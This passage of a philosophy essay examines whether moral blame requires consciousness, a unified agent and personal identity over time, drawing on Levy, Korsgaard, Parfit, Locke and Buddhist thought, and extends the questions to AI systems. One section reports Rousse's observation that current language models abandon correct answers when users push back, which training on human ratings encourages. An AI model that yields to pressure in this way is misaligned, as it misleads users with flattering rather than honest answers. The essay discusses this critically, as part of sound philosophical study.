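Local processes can still produce complicated behaviour. Levy describes a woman who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem, got out of bed, logged on to her computer and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends for dinner and drinks. Afterwards she remembered none of it. He explains such cases by "action scripts", chains of movements practised so often that each one triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear. A script can respond to the surroundings, but only to the kinds of information that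 practice has built into it, and not to other things that the person would immediately recognise as important if she were aware of them. Levy thinks action scripts also explain the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking, and whom a jury acquitted.

Levy then applies this to the two main families of theories of responsibility. On the first, people are responsible for acts that express what they value. Levy thinks that what a person values depends on her attitudes taken together, so a single attitude doesn't represent her unless it has been checked for conflict with the others. That check can happen only when the brain broadcasts the attitude. On the second, people are responsible for acts they control. Fischer and Ravizza hold that control means responding to reasons in a regular pattern, but Levy argues that a person can't weigh a consideration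 she is unaware of. Levy concludes that both families require awareness, even though many of their defenders deny it.

This explains his verdict on the police chief experiment. Participants were aware of a plausible criterion, such as street experience, and could check it against their values and find it acceptable, but they could not check the preference for a man that had led them to choose that criterion.

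Levy's notion of awareness is close to access consciousness. Information must be easy to retrieve, so that ordinary cues would bring it to mind without a leading question, and it must already be guiding what the person does. This kind of awareness does not require felt experience. Levy says that philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that work exactly as people do but have no experiences, would "lack nothing in the way of awareness". His argument therefore supports the integration condition but not the third condition, felt experience.

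It also doesn't require people to know about everything that influences them. In an experiment by Darley and Batson, theology students at Princeton passed a man slumped and moaning in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those in no hurry, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Levy holds the students responsible whether or not they realised how much the hurry affected them, because they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help.

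Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, replies that Levy should excuse many more people than this. He cites an experiment in which participants unscrambled sentences and then had to interrupt a conversation to report that they had finished. If the sentences contained words like "obnoxious", 67% interrupted, compared with 38% after neutral words and 16% after polite ones. None of the participants suspected that the words had affected them. Caruso thinks they probably had some invented reason in mind, like the people who rated the police chiefs. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many results of this kind, but even if this one holds up, it differs from the police chief case. Interrupting is rude whatever caused it, and people usually know they are doing it, whereas preferring the better-educated candidate is sexist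 only because of its cause, which the raters didn't know.

### Blame without awareness

Critics of the consciousness thesis often begin with Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has a chance to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to do it, but he can't bring himself to, and most readers admire him for this. Arpaly (2003) argues in *Unprincipled virtue* that Huck responds to the features of the situation that make helping Jim right, and that this earns praise even if he doesn't know he is doing it. Cruelty or selfishness can earn blame in the same way.

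Arpaly still gives integration some role. In an earlier paper, *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argued that praise and blame depend on how deep a person's motives are and how little they conflict with her other deep attitudes. On this view, a motive can be a large part of who someone is even if she has never noticed it. Huck's sympathy for Jim may fit the rest of his character better than his opinions about slavery do.

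Smith reaches a similar conclusion from her view that all moral responsibility is answerability. She describes a woman who sincerely holds egalitarian views but still finds herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire him. It makes sense to ask the woman to justify this, because what people say they believe doesn't determine what they treat as a reason.

George Sher's book *Who Knew?* is about people who miss something they should have noticed. In one of his cases, Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her own son, thinking he is a burglar. Sher rejects what he calls the searchlight view, that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. He thinks Joliet is responsible because she had evidence that she was acting wrongly, her failure to recognise this fell below a standard she could have met, and the failure came from her tendency to panic, which is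 part of what makes her who she is. But the review of *Who Knew?* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that "responsible" can mean several things in such cases. A reader may agree that Sher's ferry pilot, who daydreams and hits some rocks, is responsible, but mean only that he should lose his licence. Similarly, Joliet's panic is attributable to her, but few people would be angry with her.

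Peter Carruthers (2011) argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* that people find out about their own beliefs and intentions with the same mental faculty they use to interpret other people's. He and Matt King inferred that nobody is ever directly conscious of an attitude and that theories of responsibility should do without conscious attitudes, which challenges the consciousness thesis. Levy replied in *A role for consciousness after all* that this evidence need not worry philosophers, because what matters is awareness of an attitude's content, however one becomes aware of it. That seems right, because someone who works out from her own sharp remarks that she resents her sister can then ask whether the resentment is fair, just as she could if she had found it by looking inward.

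A second objection is more serious for Levy. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, accept the global workspace theory but argue that the brain evaluates information before broadcasting it. At a noisy party, a guest absorbed in one conversation will often notice her own name in another. She could not do this unless some process was already monitoring the other conversation and checking it against what matters to her. King and Carruthers think that this process weighs sights, sounds and memories against a person's goals and values, and that those it ranks highest become conscious.

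They also explain the sleepwalking case differently. Brain imaging suggests that most areas involved in decisions and evaluation shut down during sleepwalking, while pathways for movement stay active. On their account, Parks is excused because his values played no part in what he did, not merely because he was unconscious. If they are right, Levy could be correct that blame requires integration but wrong to think that only consciousness can provide it.

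### A forgotten anniversary and an unnoticed prejudice

People who forget a friend's birthday tend to feel guilty and apologise, and the friend usually thinks they should. A defender of the consciousness thesis can try to trace the blame back to an earlier moment when the forgetful person knew the risk, for example when she decided not to bother with a reminder. But often there was no such moment, because she also forgot to set a reminder. Even when there was, the earlier fault may be much smaller than the later one. King and Carruthers borrow an example from Sher, in which taking a dog along on errands on a hot day is less bad than forgetting it in the car.

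Levy discusses a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. In some sense she knows what day it is, since this knowledge guides her choice. But plenty of cues have failed to bring it to mind, so it isn't easily available to her. Levy denies that the necklace shows she is responsible for forgetting.

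King and Carruthers suggest that the date in her diary may have activated the memory, which then failed to get her attention because her mind gave it a lower priority than planning the evening. If so, her husband has some reason to say that she doesn't care enough. How much reason he has depends on what took priority. A crisis at work would partly excuse her, but a fantasy football league would not.

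This fits the way people talk about forgetting, but it has a harsh consequence when King and Carruthers apply it to parents who leave a child in a hot car. They accept that some of these parents may have lacked proper concern for the child at the time. It seems more likely that the competition for attention is a poor measure of what people value. A parent's love for a child is as deep and well integrated as any attitude, yet the thought of being late for a meeting can still take up the parent's attention instead. Levy could say that this competition takes place between parts of the parent's mind and is not the parent's own judgement.

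King and Carruthers also admit that we seldom have enough evidence to tell whether the memory was active. A single lapse is therefore weak evidence about anyone's values. If the wife forgets the anniversary every year but never forgets the football, her husband has much better evidence about hers, and he doesn't need to know anything about her brain to have it.

The two sides disagree about what kind of mental state underlies prejudice. Carruthers thinks an implicit stereotype may be an ordinary generalisation, like "mosquitoes bite", which people would voice if their other attitudes didn't hold them back. In support, he and King cite evidence that the gap between people's implicit and stated attitudes narrows when they have to answer quickly or while distracted. If this is right, a man who turns down a better-qualified woman may reveal something he believes.

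Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, argues that implicit attitudes are too erratic to be beliefs, and calls them "patchy endorsements". People will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but the premium shrinks if someone has washed the clothes since, which looks like a crude inference. But in experiments by Paul Rozin, participants were uneasy about a label that read "not poison", as if the "not" were missing. Believing that something is not poisonous wouldn't normally make people uneasy about it.

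The man's choice is sexist because he is insensitive to how good the woman is. In a companion piece, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Levy argues that this insensitivity shows that the man lacks the control that blame requires. On its own, this argument would also excuse an open sexist, who is insensitive in the same way, and nobody excuses him. Levy needs to add that the open sexist knows about his attitude and has had the chance to reject it.

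Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, reply that people also have the chance to reject many of their unconscious attitudes. If the man had cared enough about equality, he would have looked for his bias. This is a fair criticism of someone who has heard about bias in hiring and ignored it. Levy could largely agree, because his claim covers only direct responsibility. He accepts that people who discover their biases may have a duty to address them, and he praises orchestras that audition players behind a screen.

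The dispute is hardest to settle when a man has never had any hint of his bias. It seems harsh to blame him much, but the woman he rejected can still ask him to explain his choice and reconsider it. Awareness may therefore matter more for accountability than for answerability.

### What makes a deliberator one agent

Levy assumes that there is one agent whose values an act can express. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, accepts this for the sake of argument but contends that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents.

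One reason to think a culpable agent must be unified is that a human body can do only one thing at a time. If the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to her limbs, neither half will get anything done until they settle on a plan. Korsgaard compares the two hemispheres to a married couple who share a home and, ideally, communicate.

A second reason comes from what it is like to deliberate. Someone torn between finishing her work and going home thinks as though she were something over and above both desires and had to choose between them. To choose, she needs some principle or way of choosing that she regards as her own. Even if the stronger desire always wins in the end, she can't deliberate by assuming that it will and waiting to see which one is stronger.

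Korsgaard extends this to unity over time. Careers and friendships make sense only for someone who will be around to continue them, so a person who chooses them already identifies with her future. Korsgaard says that each of us is one person because we have one life to lead, which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person. She compares a person to a state. A nation may be no more than people with a shared history and territory, but they become a state by adopting a procedure for making decisions together.

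The argument from the body establishes less than the argument from deliberation. A body needs some way of settling conflicts, but a crude one is enough. A rat has to settle conflicts because it has only one body, and the water company's program has to settle whether each pump is on or off. An agent that treats some reasons as its own is a much better candidate for blame than either.

Even so, Korsgaard describes how agents must see themselves while they are deciding, and other people can judge them from a different position. Sher makes this point in defending his view of Joliet. She could deliberate only with what she was aware of, but others can consider what she should have noticed. Similarly, an agent who must see herself as unified may not be, and the argument doesn't show that this excuses her.

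In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane separates the unity of an agent from the unity of a body, arguing that a rational point of view unifies an agent. This point of view is a set of beliefs, preferences and other attitudes from which deliberation proceeds, together with a commitment to resolving conflicts among them and judging what is best, all things considered. It is not a stream of experience, and it need not belong to exactly one human being. A group can share a rational point of view if its members pool their reasons and decide together for the sake of a common project. Alfie and Bettie, the hyper-married couple, come close to this.

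One human being could also have several rational points of view. A man might fix prices with his competitors at work and be a scrupulous treasurer of a charity at weekends. He never weighs the commitments of one role against those of the other, because nothing he is trying to do requires it. If the separation went far enough, Rovane's account would allow two agents in one body.

Korsgaard also accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", including corporations and states. But she thinks sharing a body gives the parts of a human mind an overwhelming need to form one agent, at least with present technology. Rovane thinks the need for unity depends on what the agent is trying to do.

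This difference matters for blame. If the treasurer and the price-fixer are two agents, the treasurer could protest that he has never fixed a price. Most people would find this hard to accept, because he could compare his two roles any evening, and his customers could reasonably ask why he hasn't. People might have to accept the protest if the roles were so completely separated that he couldn't compare them. His ability to make the comparison seems to matter more than whether he has made it.

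Korsgaard and Rovane both hold that agents become unified by acting and reasoning, and do not need a self that existed beforehand. So even if Metzinger and Dennett are right that the self is constructed, some agents could still be unified enough to blame.

### Unity in artificial agents

An AI system may have no single body or life that forces unity on it, so its designers may have to build some in. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system needs some unity even to be an agent. Some philosophers call a system an agent if its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of goals, which requires some consistency. Others require the system to have real internal representations of goals and of ways to achieve them, but a system could have all of these and still keep undoing its own work.

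Shea describes a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also to have his friends think well of him. He has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, because if he puts his appetite first at one moment and his reputation first at the next, he may achieve neither. Shea therefore proposes that mechanisms for keeping goals consistent should count towards how much of an agent a system is. More sophisticated systems have a greater need for these mechanisms, because there are more ways for one action to defeat the purpose of another.

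Shea's claim is about agency, not blame, but a system that isn't an agent can't be culpable for anything it does. Suppose the improved pump program changed every minute how much weight it gives to safety. It might stop and start the pumps all night without keeping either the bill or the water level low. It would then be more natural to call the program broken than to blame it.

Answerability may demand a more specific kind of unity. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, ties it to agency, norms and unity. An answerable subject makes up its own mind, holds itself to standards such as truth, and does both from a single standpoint. Rousse breaks this down into six abilities. The subject must be able to:

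1. guide itself by the rules of the practices it takes part in;
2. form commitments about what is the case;
3. keep them over time;
4. notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence;
5. revise them because they are mistaken;
6. explain all this to others when asked.

Someone who sees a food truck's window shut as rain approaches may judge that the truck is closed. If the window opens again, she ought to withdraw the judgement. A cat that associates the sound of a tin opener with food also has expectations, but Rousse denies that the cat can ask whether they are justified.

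Rousse argues that current language models are not answerable in this sense. They often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user challenges it, and training on human ratings encourages this. When a model replies that it was mistaken, he thinks it is producing a suitable response rather than withdrawing something it was committed to. He also notes that what a model learns in one conversation usually does not carry over to the next.

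The first observation is evidence of weak commitment, though commitment comes in degrees and people also give in to pressure. One could test how often a model holds firm against bad objections and yields to good ones. Keeping a record of its claims between conversations would address part of the last problem. Rousse would still ask whether the model changes its answer *because* the evidence shows that the answer was wrong, which he thinks takes more than being caused to change it. But people also change their minds through causes in their brains, so he needs to say which arrangement of causes is the right one. He starts to answer this by proposing that a system would need to store its commitments, detect conflicts among them, have a built-in drive towards truth, and make lasting revisions when it turns out to be wrong.

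Rousse thinks these abilities are necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. He also takes seriously a suggestion he attributes to Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton that a system might have these abilities without any felt experience.

### How much unity is enough

Requiring complete unity is too demanding, since no human being has it. Shea remarks that substantial incoherence is normal in people. *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning 2015) criticises the ideal of a mind without conflict, and with it the claim that conflict impairs agency.

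Sebo, in *Multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014), argues that someone can rationally reach one verdict on behalf of "part of me" and another on behalf of "me", and then act on the first. A woman at a party might judge that the sociable part of her would do best to stay for another drink, but that she herself would do best to leave. If she stays and then drives home drunk, her inner conflict does not excuse her.

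Unity may instead affect how much blame someone deserves. King and Carruthers compare a committed racist who makes a racist remark with someone who makes an insensitive comment that is out of character. The first remark reflects more of the speaker's values, and he seems more to blame for it. They similarly compare someone who carefully works out the most hurtful thing to say with someone who says the same words without thinking after a hard day.

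If culpability requires a minimum of unity, the requirement probably concerns the particular act. The information that makes the act wrong has to be able to reach the values and plans that could have stopped it. The drunk driver meets this standard because she knew the risk, didn't want to hurt anyone, and could bring that knowledge to bear on that wish. Parks does not meet it. The people who rated the police chiefs are somewhere in between, since their values were active but they were unaware of their preference.

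The standard has to include connections the agent could easily have made. Otherwise it would excuse a manager who is unaware of a danger only because she told her staff not to send her any safety reports.

The improved pump program could pass this test, because its flood forecast affects a plan that gives weight to people's safety. The original program was also unified, but around a goal that did not include people's safety.

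## Whether a constructed self can deserve blame for the past

People usually blame someone after the act, sometimes decades later. If a mind constructs its self and keeps revising it, a person may have a very different self when they are blamed than when they acted. John Locke took up this problem in 1694, in a chapter on identity he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

Locke distinguishes a human being, which is a living body, from a person, which is a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he also thinks of a person as something others can hold accountable. A person extends into the past as far as their consciousness does. If someone has lost all consciousness of a theft, the human being who committed it still exists but the person who committed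 it doesn't, and Locke thinks it would be unjust to punish that human being for it. Human courts can't tell real forgetting from pretended forgetting, but Locke expects God to do so on the Day of Judgement.

Being conscious of an act isn't enough to deserve blame for it. *John Locke on Personal Identity* treats this consciousness as necessary for punishment on Locke's theory, but not sufficient. A visitor who breaks a Ming vase because a child crashes into him may remember it vividly and still have done nothing wrong.

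In 1785 Thomas Reid answered Locke with a story, which Futility Closet's *Mistaken Identity* (2008) reprints. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer, who captures an enemy standard in his first campaign and still remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer, so the general must be the boy. But the general has no consciousness of the flogging, so on Locke's theory he is also not the boy.

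A defender of Locke has to decide whether being the same person requires direct memory or only a chain of memories. If it requires direct memory, the general didn't rob the orchard, but then the memory connection can't be identity, because it links the boy to the officer and the officer to the general without linking the boy to the general. If a chain is enough, the general is the boy, and Locke must give up the idea that forgetting a deed clears someone of it.

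Parfit (1973), in *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, calls the direct links "connectedness" and the chains of them "continuity". The links include character and intention as well as memory. He defines continuity so that only connectedness comes in degrees. Similarly, some relatives are closer than others, but a distant cousin is still a relative.

Reid thought that a person is something simple, that personal identity has no degrees, and that memory is only evidence of it (Speaks 2006, *Thomas Reid on personal identity*). On his view, the general in his story robbed the orchard as a boy whether or not anyone remembers it. On one reading of Locke, "consciousness" doesn't mean memory and always involves concern for what one is conscious of. That reading might answer Reid's objection, but a burglar who remembered every detail of his crime and had stopped caring about it might then no longer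 be accountable, which seems wrong.

### Dividing an offender

Parfit, a reductionist, thinks a person's existence consists only in a body, a brain and a series of connected physical and mental events. Once someone knows all of these and how they are connected, there is no further fact to discover about whether the general is the boy. To keep asking would be like knowing everything about a club's members, rules and meetings and still wondering whether it was really the same club.

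He supports this with imaginary cases of fission, in which one person divides into two. Suppose each half of a fraudster's brain could sustain all his memories and character, and a surgeon puts each half into a different new body. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* calls the two resulting people Lefty and Righty. Both remember planning the fraud and still admire how clever it was.

The fraudster can't be both Lefty and Righty, since they are two people. They wake up in separate beds, and Righty feels nothing when someone tickles Lefty. It would be arbitrary to say that the fraudster is Lefty and not Righty. The remaining option is that he is neither. If people can deserve punishment only for what they themselves did, then neither Lefty nor Righty deserves any, and a fraudster could escape justice by having a surgeon divide him.

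This is hard to believe. Had Righty's half of the brain died during the operation, most people would say that Lefty was the fraudster and deserved to go to prison. Lefty's brain, memories and character are the same in both versions, so it is hard to see how Righty's survival could clear him. Parfit concludes that psychological connections matter in such cases, rather than identity. David Lewis, who invented the two gods, argued instead that in cases like this two people shared the original body all along, which would mean that both of them committed the fraud.

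Suppose Lefty and Righty both deserve punishment for the fraud, which warrants ten years in prison. If each serves ten, dividing the offender has doubled the total punishment. If each serves five, what Lefty deserves depends on whether Righty exists, and Lefty's sentence should double if Righty dies before sentencing. Ten years each seems less strange, because courts don't divide a murderer's sentence by the number of accomplices. But nobody has ever had to judge a case like this, so people's reactions to it are weak evidence about what Lefty and Righty deserve. They are better evidence about why people blame Lefty, since his memories and character incline them to do so.

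### Whether desert needs a further fact

If desert depends on psychological connections, it may weaken as they do over a lifetime. Parfit suggests that an offender who is now only weakly connected to the self who committed the crime may deserve less punishment. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. The man may no longer deserve punishment, although he isn't ill and the crime was serious. Parfit compares a criminal's later self to a sane accomplice, whose deserved punishment depends on how deeply he was involved in the crime.

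The verdict on the old man is plausible, but memory is the wrong basis for deciding how much blame someone deserves. A woman who thinks every day, with horror, about a driver she killed is strongly connected to that night by memory. A man who did the same thing and never thought about it again has a weaker connection, but he hardly deserves less blame. Parfit could reply that the connections that matter are those of character, especially the attitudes that led to the crime. The woman has lost the recklessness that caused the death, while the man may still have it. This is a better answer, though it makes Parfit's proposal look much like the ordinary view that people who have reformed deserve some leniency.

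Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from reductionism. Some argue that only a deep further fact could make a person deserve punishment for something in the past, so without such a fact nobody deserves any. Others hold that desert doesn't require such a fact. In 1984 Parfit thought both positions were defensible. He later rejected desert in *On What Matters*, but *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment* attributes this to his views about determinism and free will, so his rejection of it doesn't show that reductionism alone rules out desert. *D. Parfit's Reductionism's Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law can accept that identity comes in degrees without giving up their core principles.

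A thought experiment of Locke's favours the second conclusion. He imagines a man whose soul once belonged to Nestor or Thersites, two of the Greeks at the siege of Troy, but who has no consciousness of anything they did. If the further fact is a soul, this man has it, yet blaming him for what Thersites said to Agamemnon would be absurd. Without any connections of memory, character or intention, the further fact would not seem to justify any blame. Someone could still insist that desert requires both the connections and the further fact, but they would have to explain what the further fact adds. Korsgaard's reply that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as single agents doesn't depend on the further fact either.

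### The mango thief

Buddhist philosophers faced this problem long before Locke. The Buddha taught that there is no permanent self, and that a person is a changing configuration of physical matter, feelings, recognition, dispositions and consciousness. He also taught that people's deeds bring them reward or suffering, in this life or a later one. Opponents objected that without selves there would be nobody to hold responsible, as Finnigan (2022) explains in *Karma, Moral Responsibility, and Buddhist Ethics*.

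In the *Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the king raises a version of this objection with the monk Nāgasena. He asks whether people would escape the results of their evil deeds if nobody passes from one body to the next. In Access to Insight's translation, *Questions on Distinguishing Characteristics*, Nāgasena asks in return why a man who steals mangoes should be punished, since the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. The king answers that the stolen mangoes exist because of the planted ones. Nāgasena says the same is true of deeds, because what one mind and body does leads to the birth of another. In the Sacred Texts version, the thief himself pleads before a king that he did not take the mangoes the owner planted.

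The thief's plea clearly fails, and it shows that a claim on something can survive that thing's replacement. But causal descent can't be enough for blame, since a thief's son exists because of the thief and isn't to blame for the theft. Nāgasena himself compares rebirth to a boy learning a verse from his teacher, where the boy's knowledge comes from the teacher's although nothing has moved from one to the other. Nobody would punish the boy for the teacher's crimes. The Buddhist account needs a criterion for which causal connections carry blame, and the Buddha's emphasis on volition suggests that they are the ones that run through someone's intentions.

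Later Buddhists disagreed about how a momentary event could have a moral result years afterwards. According to Finnigan, the Yogācāra school proposed an underlying "store-consciousness" where deeds leave seeds that sprout when conditions are right. Some philosophers of the rival Madhyamaka school objected that this brought the enduring self back under another name.

### Siderits and Goodman

Mark Siderits defends responsibility using the Buddhist distinction between conventional and ultimate truth. In his chapter of Repetti's collection *Buddhist Perspectives on Free Will*, he argues that a building can't be identical to its atoms, because it is one thing and they are many, but it can't be separate from them either. He concludes that buildings don't ultimately exist. Talking about them is still useful, and "I am in this hall" is conventionally true because of how the atoms are arranged. Persons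 are like buildings in this respect, since ultimately there are only events such as feelings, desires and intentions, and "person" is a convenient way of grouping them.

Siderits places responsibility at the conventional level. When Kim shoots Lee, people blame Kim, not Kim's hand or one of Kim's desires. The claim that earlier events caused Kim's intention belongs to the ultimate level, where there are no persons to excuse or condemn. Siderits (2008) argues that determinism seems to threaten responsibility only when people mix the vocabulary of persons with that of their parts. He calls this view paleo-compatibilism and says that, as far as he knows, no Indian Buddhist philosopher held it.

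In *Buddhist Reductionism and Free Will*, Repetti (2012) objects that people who worry about free will want to know whether two claims are true in the same sense. Telling them that one is true ultimately and the other conventionally doesn't answer that question. The distinction may also protect responsibility too well. If a tumour caused Kim's intention to shoot, that seems relevant to how much blame Kim deserves. Siderits could allow for this by describing the tumour in conventional terms, as something that happened to Kim, but he would then have to explain why ordinary causes, described the same way, don't raise the same doubt.

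Charles Goodman, in another chapter of the same collection, thinks that Buddhists should give up the kind of responsibility that makes resentment appropriate. He bases his argument on Śāntideva, a Buddhist monk who wrote in India in about the eighth century:

1. Anger at someone is appropriate only if that person is the independent, autonomous source of their actions.
2. Nobody whose agency consists of impersonal causal processes is such a source.
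3. The agency of every sentient being consists of impersonal causal processes.
4. So anger at sentient beings is never appropriate.

Goodman argues that anger contains a false judgement about the person it is aimed at, which is a separate claim from his view that anger is often harmful. Repetti (2012), in *Buddhist Hard Determinism*, attributes Goodman's position partly to determinism, but in the chapter Goodman says that it makes no difference whether the impersonal processes are deterministic, because his position rests on there being no basic self behind them.

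Goodman denies only that people can deserve to suffer just because of what they did, whatever good or harm the suffering does. He still accepts some uses of blame. It can be true that someone is lazy, and telling them so may help them. Practices of reward and punishment may also be worth having for their effects, and they can create a limited kind of desert, much as the rules of a race determine who deserves the prize.

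The argument's weakest point is its first premise. A woman who is angry that her brother lied to her may believe only that he knew the truth and chose to deceive her for money. This could be true even if his agency consists entirely of impersonal processes. If her anger also includes the thought that he deserves to suffer, Goodman has a stronger case. Repetti's own chapter defends "agentless agency", the view that people can regulate their desires and respond to reasons without a substantial self. These abilities are very close to what earlier sections called control and reasons-responsiveness, and Śāntideva's argument does not show that people lack them.

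Goodman acknowledges that people who stop believing in free will may stop trying to behave better. To counteract this, he turns to Śāntideva's advice to hold oneself responsible for one's wrongs but not one's virtues, and other people responsible for their virtues but not their wrongs. He admits that this is extremely implausible as philosophy, since people are fundamentally alike, but thinks it might correct their habit of excusing themselves and condemning others.

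### Agents that last for seconds

In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo supposes that each person becomes a new agent every few seconds, and argues that people could still be responsible for most of their past. He compares these brief agents to American presidential administrations. An administration has four to eight years to get anything done, and an agent has perhaps four to eight seconds, so each has to build on what its predecessors did and leave something its successors will continue.

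Nobody blames a new president directly for an old war, but a person can be responsible in other ways for what someone else did. A getaway driver is complicit in an assassination because he shares the plan. A person who hands over a gun and can foresee a shooting is indirectly responsible for it. Sebo also imagines identical twins who both drive drunk, one of whom happens to kill a child. The child's family can fairly criticise the luckier twin for being disposed to do the same. Someone who inherits drug money may be liable to give it back even though she did nothing wrong.

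Sebo then applies these ideas to infidelity. One man goes to the gym and the bar partly hoping to have an affair, though he may not admit this to himself. After he has one, he would gladly have another. All his brief selves share the plan, so the self who comes home is complicit. Another man is faithful until a trip to Las Vegas brings out a side of him he didn't know about. He then confesses and makes amends. The self who confesses was not complicit in the affair and could not have foreseen it, but he shares some of the character that led to it and has to take responsibility on behalf of the whole person. He can't simply tell his wife that someone else did it, though Sebo thinks he can reasonably add that "the real me would never do this to you".

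The example of Las Vegas doesn't favour brief agents as clearly as Sebo suggests. We could just as naturally say that one man did something out of character and deserves somewhat less blame for it. The theory also has an awkward result for sudden, uncharacteristic crimes. If an ordinarily gentle man kills a stranger in a rage, the self who is directly to blame no longer exists by the time the police arrive, and the self they arrest may be only criticisable and liable. Still, Sebo needs to show only that short-lived agents would leave most of our practices intact. He largely succeeds, partly because he lets agents who share a plan form a longer-lasting collective agent, which others can praise or blame directly.

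### People who do not feel they were there

Galen Strawson argues in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that some real people, whom he calls Episodic, experience themselves a little like this. When they think of themselves as an inner self rather than as a whole human being, they have little or no sense that this self existed in the further past or will exist in the further future. People he calls Diachronic do have that sense. Strawson says he is Episodic. He remembers from the inside how he fell out of a boat, with the water rushing up toward him, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now.

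Many philosophers and psychologists have claimed that a good life requires people to see their lives as a continuing story. Strawson replies that the past can shape how people act without their thinking about it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing. Someone can be a loyal friend without being good at recalling shared experiences. He also accepts that his past is his as a human being and has special moral relevance to him now.

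An Episodic man who broke a promise ten years ago can therefore know that he broke it, apologise and make amends. He may not be able to feel remorse as a Diachronic person might, but people can feel bad about an act without the sense of having been there, as parents do when they are ashamed of what their children did. Strawson's evidence is mostly his own experience and his reading of other writers, which shows that people differ but not how common Episodic people are. He also believes, for separate reasons, that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. His defence of Episodic people shows that they are no worse placed than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame.

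Parfit, Siderits, Sebo and Strawson all explain how someone can answer for the past without an inner subject that lasts from the act to the blame. Even Goodman keeps the practices that do some good. But their offenders are humans who had a point of view when they acted. The fraudster knew he was cheating his clients, and the man in Las Vegas knew he was married. If the water company copied its improved pump program onto two machines after the flood, both copies would have the record of the decision and the priorities that led to it. On a view like Parfit's, each copy could inherit whatever blame the original program deserved, but the original might not have deserved any.

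## The argument that blame needs someone to whom things matter

If both copies of the pump program did inherit blame for the flood, it is unclear what anyone could do about it. A human controller who let the underpass flood to save money might feel guilty, go to prison, or try to make it up to the driver's family. The water company could delete both copies, but nobody would expect them to mind. Some philosophers conclude that blaming such a system makes no sense. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

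1. Holding an agent accountable means expecting it to feel guilty, imposing a sanction on it, or asking it to make amends.
2. These responses make sense only if things can go well or badly for the agent.
3. Things can go well or badly only for a being with a point of view.
4. So an agent without a point of view cannot be accountable.

The conclusion covers only accountability. A system might still be answerable even if nothing could go badly for it.

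In the third step, "point of view" could mean felt experience or only a set of preferences, as in Rovane's account of a rational point of view. Which meaning the argument needs depends on the response being considered. Guilt gives the strongest support for the felt-experience reading, since it is hard to imagine guilt that doesn't hurt. A system could record that it had done wrong and change its plans, which would serve some of the purposes of guilt, but few people would call that feeling guilty. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* extends the point to praise and punishment, arguing that they are rational only as responses to beings that can have conscious states like pride and shame.

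Sanctions seem to need only preferences, because a sanction has to be unwelcome, and an outcome is unwelcome to an agent that prefers to avoid it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that anyone who takes part in a system of justice must respond to penalties. In humans this depends partly on conscious suffering, as when an official dreads jail because she values her limited time. But they add that although a government office's staff must respond to penalties, they need not have the moral standing that usually comes with the ability to suffer.

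Amends require even less. Compensation helps the driver's family whether or not the payer minds paying. But most people want an apology to express remorse, which raises the same problem as guilt.

The second step has to mean that an accountable agent is, or was, the kind of being for which things can go badly. It can't require that a particular response actually hurts the agent, because a hermit who would be content in a cell can still deserve to be there, and people are angry at the dead, whom no sanction can affect.

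### Whether anything can matter to a system that feels nothing

Korsgaard defends the third step in *Fellow Creatures*, her 2018 book about what people owe to other animals. She argues that whatever is good is good *for* some creature with its own perspective. Oil is good for an engine in the sense that it helps the engine run, but running doesn't matter to the engine. An animal keeps itself going by experiencing some things as attractive and others as threatening, so its condition matters from its own point of view. Korsgaard thinks things can be good or bad in the morally important sense only for beings like this.

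Korsgaard has conscious animals in mind, but her contrast with the engine doesn't show whether consciousness makes the difference, because an animal also has aims and the engine has none. A machine that maintained itself and classified its surroundings as helpful or dangerous would be somewhere in between. Shepherd and Levy note in *Consciousness and Morality* that philosophers have not settled what about consciousness makes it seem so important for moral status and responsibility.

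Andrew Lee argues that consciousness makes things matter. He holds that a being has welfare only if it can be conscious, but that things it never experiences can still affect its welfare. A scientist's life might go better because her theory is true, even if she dies before anyone confirms it. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain in *AI Wellbeing*, Lee requires only the capacity for consciousness because someone's life can improve while she is in a dreamless sleep. They object that a being could have this capacity and never use it. Lee would then have to say that things could go well or badly for a being that never experienced anything, which weakens the intuition behind his view.

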